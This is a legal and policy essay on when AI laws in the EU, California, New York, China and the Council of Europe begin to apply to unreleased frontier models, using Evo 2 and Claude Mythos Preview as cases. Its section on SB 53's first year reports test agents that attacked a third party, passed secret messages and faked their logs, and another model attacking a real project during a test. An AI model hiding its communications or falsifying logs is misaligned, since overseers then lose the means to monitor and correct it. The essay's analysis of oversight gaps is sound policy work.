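In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame the resistance of three E. coli strains to the natural virus used as the template. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors occasionally use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The worry is about what people might do with later models and other viruses.

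### How Evo 2 escapes the AI Act

Arc has a good claim to the scientific-use exclusion. It is a non-profit that published its methods in Nature as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) and gave away the model, code and training data. Nvidia's purpose is harder to describe as purely scientific. It offers Evo 2 on BioNeMo, its drug discovery platform, and companies generally need a paid enterprise licence to use Nvidia's packaged version in production. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, an Nvidia director presented the release as help for scientists around the world. The director may well be sincere, but Nvidia also sells the chips those scientists will use to run the model.

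So a strict regulator could find two purposes, as with AlphaFold 3. Evo 2 is still the better case for the exclusion, because drug companies that compete with Nvidia's customers can download the same weights. But if Wernick and Meding are right that the exclusion does not cover publication, the open release creates another problem.

Losing the research exclusion would make little difference to Evo 2, because it is probably too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. Its training used 22 times the European Commission's computation threshold, but the Commission also requires that a model generate language or pictures, and Evo 2 generates neither. The Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, which falls outside the rules because it only forecasts the weather.

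The narrow reading, under which Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model, should win, but there are arguments against it. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on large amounts of data without human labels, should count as general, and Evo 2 fits that description. The Commission also accepts that a model may exceptionally be general-purpose without meeting its two tests. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* even calls Evo 2 "general-purpose", though only in the sense of general within genomics. One could also argue that DNA is text, since people write it in letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. But the Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason about almost anything, whereas Evo 2 can do many things with genomes and very little else.

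According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission raised its threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 operations because several of its examples below 10^23 were models that academic groups and non-profits had trained only for research. It considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The higher threshold works as a small research exemption based on computation, but it doesn't help a non-profit that trains a model as large as Evo 2.

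Even if Evo 2 were a general-purpose model, the Act would not presume that it poses a systemic risk, because its training took less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption. With the open-source exemptions, Arc would have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it is general-purpose. Recital 110 lists biological weapons among the systemic risks, yet the rules on those risks can apply to a chatbot that explains biology without applying to a model that writes genomes.

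### Laws on organisms, exports and synthetic DNA

EU biosafety law does cover scientific research. The 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, including viruses, requires laboratories to assess the risk of their work and assign it to one of four classes. A European laboratory that wanted to repeat the bacteriophage experiment would have to notify the authorities before first using its premises for such work. For the two most dangerous classes, it would need their consent in advance. A university doing pure science has the same duties as a drug company. But the directive covers organisms, so it does not apply to someone who only designs a genome on a computer.

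Export control is a weaker check on an open model. The EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed pathogens, some of their genetic material and certain related technology. Its technology controls do not cover information in the public domain or "basic scientific research", defined as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. "Principally" is a much easier test to meet than the AI Act's "sole purpose". The public-domain exception probably covers Evo 2 anyway, because Arc published the weights. A company that sent an unpublished biological model to a foreign customer might have more reason to check whether it needs a licence than a company that published its model.

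The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and make sure that the buyer has a legitimate need. A check at this later stage is sensible because a designed genome is harmless until somebody makes it, whichever model generated it. Its success would depend on how well the screening recognises sequences that do not exist in nature.

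### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would share the model through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations look for and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. The flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

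About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in that 2 June announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

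One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Approved customers could use a related model, Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but Anthropic alone decided when they were good enough. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

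*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assesses separately how dangerous Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

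The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the increase may have come from spending much more on the search. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

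The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. On a simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos Preview found more flaws than its predecessors even with vaguer instructions. Needing less precise instructions helps unskilled attackers as much as overworked defenders.

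### Is supply to chosen partners a market launch?

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos Preview on the market (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). She was probably right at the time, but only because the known partners were American. A company can place a model on the EU market without offering it to the public, and supplying one selected customer there can be enough.

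Project Glasswing looked commercial from the start. Anthropic gave participants free credits, then charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Commission's guidelines list both routes as examples of placing a model on the market. As with ChatGPT, neither the lack of a charge nor the label "research preview", which Anthropic used for the free period, made that period less commercial.

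The law firm CMS argues in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on the development exclusion, and that Glasswing probably does not count as testing in real-world conditions. The second point seems right, because the partners were using the model to repair their software, not checking whether it met the Act's requirements. But the development exclusion fits badly for the same reason, since a company that supplies a model for useful work is no longer just developing it.

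Anthropic could make a better argument from the Commission's Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing. The first few weeks of Glasswing might qualify if the partners' main job was to tell Anthropic how the model behaved. The argument would be hard to maintain by late May, when thousands of real flaws had been found and a price list had been published.

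So the answer depends mainly on where the partners use the model. Anthropic has not named all of them, but a group from more than 15 countries probably includes at least one in the EU. Many of the American partners also employ engineers there. If Anthropic allowed Microsoft's staff in Dublin to use the model under Microsoft's contract, it arguably supplied the model for use in the EU even though it signed the contract in the United States.

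| What the developer does with the model | On the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to selected companies, at least one of them in the EU | Very probably |
| Sells access to an American company whose EU staff use the model | Arguably |
| Sells access only outside the EU, and Europeans receive the repaired software | Probably not |
| Gives an EU agency access only to inspect the model | Probably not |
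| Lets nobody outside the company use it, and keeps it out of its EU offices | No |

CMS also asks whether the Act would apply if a company blocked a model in the EU but someone elsewhere used it to attack European computers. The clause on output used in the EU seems a poor fit, because the attacker is the one using the output and is outside the EU. The clause also does not apply to models.

If Mythos Preview was on the EU market, it was almost certainly a general-purpose model with systemic risk, as CMS says. CMS reads the Code of Practice as requiring signatories such as Anthropic to complete a full risk assessment two weeks before a model reaches the EU market, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. In the spring, though, the Commission could not yet have fined Anthropic for ignoring these duties.

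### What holding the model back would change

If Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous even for Glasswing and had kept it in California, criminals would have had fewer ways to get at it, but the AI Office would have lost its best argument for supervising it. Unless some internal use counts as market placement, the company would have had no duties for the model, even though the model would have been just as capable. The partners would also have lost the chance to repair their software, and outsiders would have known much less about the model.

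In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) is more hopeful about the Act, arguing that it applies from the first stage of training if the developer plans to bring the model to the EU. This reading follows the Commission's approach to duties during training. It would not have helped much with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally, though it hoped eventually to release other models of the same class. A rule that depends on the developer's release plans fails when a company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell.

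The present rule also gives developers a bad incentive. If a company's duties for a restricted model start with its first European partner, it can avoid them by inviting only Americans. The think tank CEPS (2026) complains that Glasswing's early access went to companies already large enough to be invited, and says that a head start for defenders helps only if it reaches others. European hospitals and power companies need that head start as much as anyone. There is no evidence that the AI Act influenced Anthropic's choice of partners, but the rule should not encourage the next company to leave Europeans out.

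### How European authorities got access

Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results within six days of the April announcement. Around the same time, POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, according to The Decoder. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU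 Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited an ENISA source who said this was not yet confirmed.

ENISA finally began testing in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported Regnier's confirmation on 10 September. ENISA received Mythos 5, the June successor to Claude Mythos Preview, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had given ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

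Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement, and under the AI Act the power to demand an evaluation belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore gives the Act too much credit when it calls the arrangement one of the first clear examples of the Act's system for examining dangerous models. The article notes that nobody has said whether the Commission's powers influenced the agreement, or which safeguards were on in the version ENISA is testing. If safeguards were on, the tests will reveal less about what a thief could do with the model.

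The European Commission plans to make this less dependent on goodwill. It wants to set up an EU capacity for evaluating models, which should start work in 2027, and to write guidance with ENISA on how European organisations can access advanced AI for cybersecurity. Both would be useful, but neither would give the Commission the right to examine a model that its developer has kept off the market.

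### Should danger decide?

People who want duties to depend on capability point out that a model can do the same things whatever its makers intended. A stolen research model is as useful to a thief as a stolen product. During the July test in Britain, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project although nobody involved wanted it to. Purpose is also hard for a regulator to check, while outside experts can test what a model can do. Biosafety law already works this way and has applied to European biologists for decades.

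*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges governments to treat the hacking ability of such models as a national security risk that needs urgent action. Farrell points out that EU law does not usually let companies decide alone when a medicine or an aircraft is safe enough to sell, and proposes that the most capable general-purpose models should need authorisation before they enter the market. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the EU needs to be able to check what companies declare about themselves, because the Act's most demanding duties rely on those declarations.

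The strongest argument against such a review is the delay it would cause. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, said it did a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks with the newest models. Every week a regulator spent reviewing Mythos Preview would have left the flaws found by such testing open to anyone who discovered them another way. ENISA waited more than three months for access after Anthropic agreed to it in principle, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. An approval process as long as ENISA's negotiations could have used up a large part of the defenders' head start.

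Duties on research could slow biology too. Bacteriophages may help against resistant infections, and biologists also use Evo 2 for defence. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses it to screen genetic data for signs of danger, and its developers chose to keep their code and data private. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tools the offender uses. CEPS thinks that existing law mostly covers the problem and that Europe does not need a new law.

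The argument from existing crimes is the weakest part of this case. A criminal penalty may deter a company, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service, and it comes too late for the victims of an epidemic. The medical benefits of genome models are also mostly in the future, as the title of *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* indicates. The benefits of Glasswing are already visible, so the argument about delay deserves more weight there.

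Much of the disagreement goes away once the duties are separated by how burdensome they are. Telling a regulator about a model, protecting its weights and testing it for dangerous abilities would hardly have delayed Glasswing, and Anthropic did much of this anyway. These duties could reasonably start when a model becomes dangerous, whether or not anyone has sold it. Requiring official approval before a developer could share a model with defenders would be much harder to justify.

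A capability rule would still need a workable measure, and Epoch's findings show how difficult that is. Epoch found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was clearly better. Several of the first benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. A regulator who tested the early version, or used last year's test, would have missed the improvement. Any threshold would also need regular updating, since an ability that only one company's model has in April may be common by the end of the year.

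Computation is easier to measure, but a single threshold does not suit both models. The limit of 10^25 operations covers large language models but leaves out Evo 2. A 2023 American executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but President Trump revoked the order a month before Arc released the model. The EU could adopt a similar threshold to trigger testing of genome models, rather than treat them as dangerous because of their size alone.

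Approval before release is easier to defend for open weights. Anthropic can withdraw a partner's access or add a filter if Mythos turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but Arc can't recall the copies of Evo 2 that people have already downloaded. A few weeks of outside testing before publication would be a modest delay for a model that took far longer to build, and it would be the last chance to act on the results.

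## Laws that draw the line elsewhere, from California to China

Under the AI Act, most duties apply only once a company supplies a model to somebody or puts a system to use. California and New York, by contrast, regulate developers from when they start training a very large model. China's main rules on generative AI apply only once it is offered to the public. Under a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, whether duties apply depends on what a test could do to people.

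Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco and New York trains a large language model from June to August 2026, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers then use the model for six months, mostly to write code and design the next one. The company, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, puts the original model on sale on 1 March 2027.

### California: duties from the start of training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model for which they have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The company in the example is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of its run, even though it won't pass 10^26 operations until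 mid-July.

The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

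The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those risks before it sells a model "or use[s] it extensively internally". So the company has to consider catastrophic risk in September 2026, when its engineers start to rely on the model, and again before the sale in March. Pistillo cites the internal-use duty as a sign that lawmakers in the US and Europe are paying more attention to internal use.

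Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. On the standard schedule, the office would receive about two summaries before any customer could use the model. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

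The company must publish a report on the model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use isn't deployment, and neither is giving outsiders access primarily to help develop or evaluate the model. That exception would cover giving a model to a government testing institute, but not supplying it to companies that use it to repair their software, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

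SB 53 has no general exclusion for scientific research, so a company that trained a model this large purely to study it would still be a frontier developer. Purpose matters only in the exception for outside developers and evaluators and in the definition of one kind of reportable incident.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train the same model and use it indefinitely without publishing a framework or sending the state summaries. It would still have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's whistleblower protections. But only large developers face the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A wealthy research company that never sells anything therefore gets lighter treatment in California too, because its revenue is low rather than because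 it does research.

SB 53 also leaves out smaller and more specialised models. Evo 2 used about one forty-fifth of the computation needed for the law to apply, and a genome model may not be general enough to be covered. The law doesn't require any official to approve a model, and it gives the emergency office no power to inspect one.

### The first year of SB 53

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of these rules. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, so this was the kind of pre-release incident that EU lawyers are still arguing about.

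OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
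- the way it did so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the third condition the hardest to meet.

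At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer, so the state's conclusion seems weaker than it did at the hearing. An unsupervised attack by 700 cooperating agents is also some evidence of increased catastrophic risk, although it injured nobody.

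The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since a state office would learn little from a list of stolen passwords. But an unreleased model that escapes a test and attacks a third party is close to the law's central concern. Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is hard to answer, is that the law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or increased risk, but officials often need a report to find out whether it did.

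Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which is in SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

A second dispute concerns whether OpenAI follows its own framework. In a document published in May 2026, the company promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).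 OpenAI had assessed the models under an older safety framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

If the watchdog has described the documents correctly, it has a strong case, because SB 53 lets a company write its own rules but requires it to follow them. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. A company could respond to such a complaint by promising less in its next framework, although it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

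Companies sometimes limit internal use because of risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A framework for internal use should lead to pauses like this one, but outsiders knew about it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

Formal enforcement is at an early stage. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek civil penalties under SB 53. He opened an investigation into the break-in and then subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The public should learn a little more from the emergency office's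 annual reports, which begin in 2027 but will contain only anonymous totals.

California also has two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The governor's office calls their standards the first of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

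*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. It also says California needs fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested. The defence is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the law had produced a report on the year's most informative incident.

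### New York: own use, then only supply to others

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. The version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating that model or others, or complying with the law. A developer's ordinary work with its finished model therefore counted as deployment.

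The exception for evaluation mentioned other frontier models, but the exception for development mentioned only the model itself. Under a literal reading, a company that used a finished model to build its successor was deploying it. The company in the example would have needed a published safety protocol, test records and suitable safeguards by September 2026, before its engineers began designing the next model. The act also banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

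This version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the original with California's wording. Deployment now means supply to a third party, so a company's own use no longer counts. The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. It also dropped a rule covering some smaller models distilled from a frontier model, which leaves the same gap for distilled models as in the EU.

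Under New York's law, large developers still have to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries every three months. New York is slightly stricter than California about this schedule, because the state must agree to any other. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, though both states define an incident the same way. The new office that runs the scheme can also require further reports by rule, so it could respond to something like the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for the legislature.

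New York imposes a filing duty that California lacks. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement if they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and people officials can contact. A large developer that trains a frontier model in New York must therefore file even if it never plans to release the model. The company in the example will be using its model in its New York office when the law takes effect, so it needs a statement on file by 1 January 2027, two months before the sale. The filing lets regulators know that the developer exists, but it doesn't describe the model or its dangers.

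The act exempts research only at certain institutions. New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) lists accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research. A company laboratory doing the same science gets no exemption. Exempting research by institution resembles EU copyright law more than the AI Act, and it avoids disputes over a company's motives. A university could therefore train a frontier model without telling the state, but this worry is mostly theoretical while such training runs cost far more than a university can spend.

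AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has enacted a similar law, and Arnold and Llerena note that its definition of a critical safety incident is identical. They want all three states to cover unreleased models more fully, because companies often test these models with safeguards removed. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports, with urgent notice only for the worst incidents. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government, because a summary that stays in one state agency doesn't reach the people who could act on it.

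### Could federal law override the states?

Congress has not overridden these laws, but the Trump administration wants it to. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a White House policy framework that calls for federal law to override state AI laws, including those on "AI development". DWT considers the California and New York laws likely targets. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

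If Congress overrode only laws on AI development, states could still regulate how people use AI, but they might lose the rules that apply before release. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California would have no separate argument for keeping that law's pre-release rules.

At the end of September 2026, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month would instead restrict development itself, but it has not become law.

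### China: an offer to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

If a company in Hangzhou followed the same timetable as the American one, it would have no duties under these measures during training or the six months of internal use. It wouldn't need a scientific purpose, because the exclusion covers a bank automating its paperwork as well as a laboratory studying language. The line is clearer than the EU's, and it puts internal use outside the measures. It is less clear whether the measures apply when a company sells a model only to other businesses, since that may not be an offer to the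 public.

A company that launches a service to the public must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures also require lawful sources of training data, respect for intellectual property and a legal basis for using personal information. As in the EU, the company is responsible at launch for choices it made before the rules applied to it.

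Rules on research ethics fill part of the gap. Since December 2023, China's trial measures on ethics review of science and technology have applied to companies as well as universities. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas, and the committee reviews projects before they start. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including those on models that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, and those on highly autonomous decision systems in situations that affect safety or health. In August 2025, the industry ministry published a draft of more detailed ethics rules for AI.

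This reverses the EU's approach, since calling a project research triggers the Chinese review rules. But the company's own committee does most of the reviewing, and the list of projects that need expert review reflects worries about social influence more than hacking or loss of control. A general chatbot might need expert review because it could influence public opinion. A coding agent that engineers use to build the next model fits the list less well, even though it may be more dangerous.

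### The Council of Europe: what a test could do

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Under this test, the convention does not cover an experiment on a deliberately flawed model in a sealed laboratory, whether a company or a university runs it. It probably would cover OpenAI's test of its hacking agents, because agents that can reach other people's computers can also reach private data. It could also cover a hospital system that ranks emergency patients, even if no doctor sees the rankings, because the system processes the patients' medical records. In each case, coverage depends on how the project could affect people outside it, not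 on the developer's reasons for running it.

The convention doesn't specify whether a model is "made available for use" when only the developer's staff can use it. The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that it is, in which case the American company's exclusion would end in September 2026.

The word "potential" could make the test too broad. Almost any experiment with personal data has some potential to interfere with privacy, and a developer has to judge this before knowing what the model will do. OpenAI, for example, thought its test was sealed. A regulator would need to assess how bad the effects could be if the containment failed, an approach closer to biosafety law than to product law.

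The convention also has little direct force because it binds the states that ratify it, not companies. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private developers or deal with their risks in some other way. The EU signed in 2024 and intends to carry out the convention mainly through the AI Act. But the Act's development exclusion may still cover a hacking test that could harm strangers, so the Act seems to require less than the convention on this point.

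### The starting points compared

The date of the example model's first duty varies by up to nine months, depending on the starting point. California's starting point is the earliest and the easiest for a company to predict, since the company knows how much computation it plans to use. China's is also easy to predict, but it comes last. The convention fits the danger of a particular test most closely, but would be the hardest for a developer to apply.

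| Law | What starts the duties | Does internal use count? | When does purpose matter? | First duty for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market placement or putting into service; the Commission wants earlier notice of the largest models | Disputed for models | It decides whether the scientific-use exclusion applies | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | When outsiders get access to develop or evaluate the model, and for one kind of incident | June 2026 |
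| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Mainly deployment, including own use | Yes, except for training, developing or evaluating | It separates use from development and testing | September 2026, had it applied |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, and for academic research at universities | 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect |
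| China, interim measures | Offering a service to the public | No | It doesn't | Before the launch in March 2027 |
| China, ethics review | Starting ethically sensitive research | Only if it is part of such research | The subject of the research matters more | Possibly before June 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Making a system available for use, or testing that could interfere with rights | Probably | It doesn't; possible effects decide | Depends on national law |
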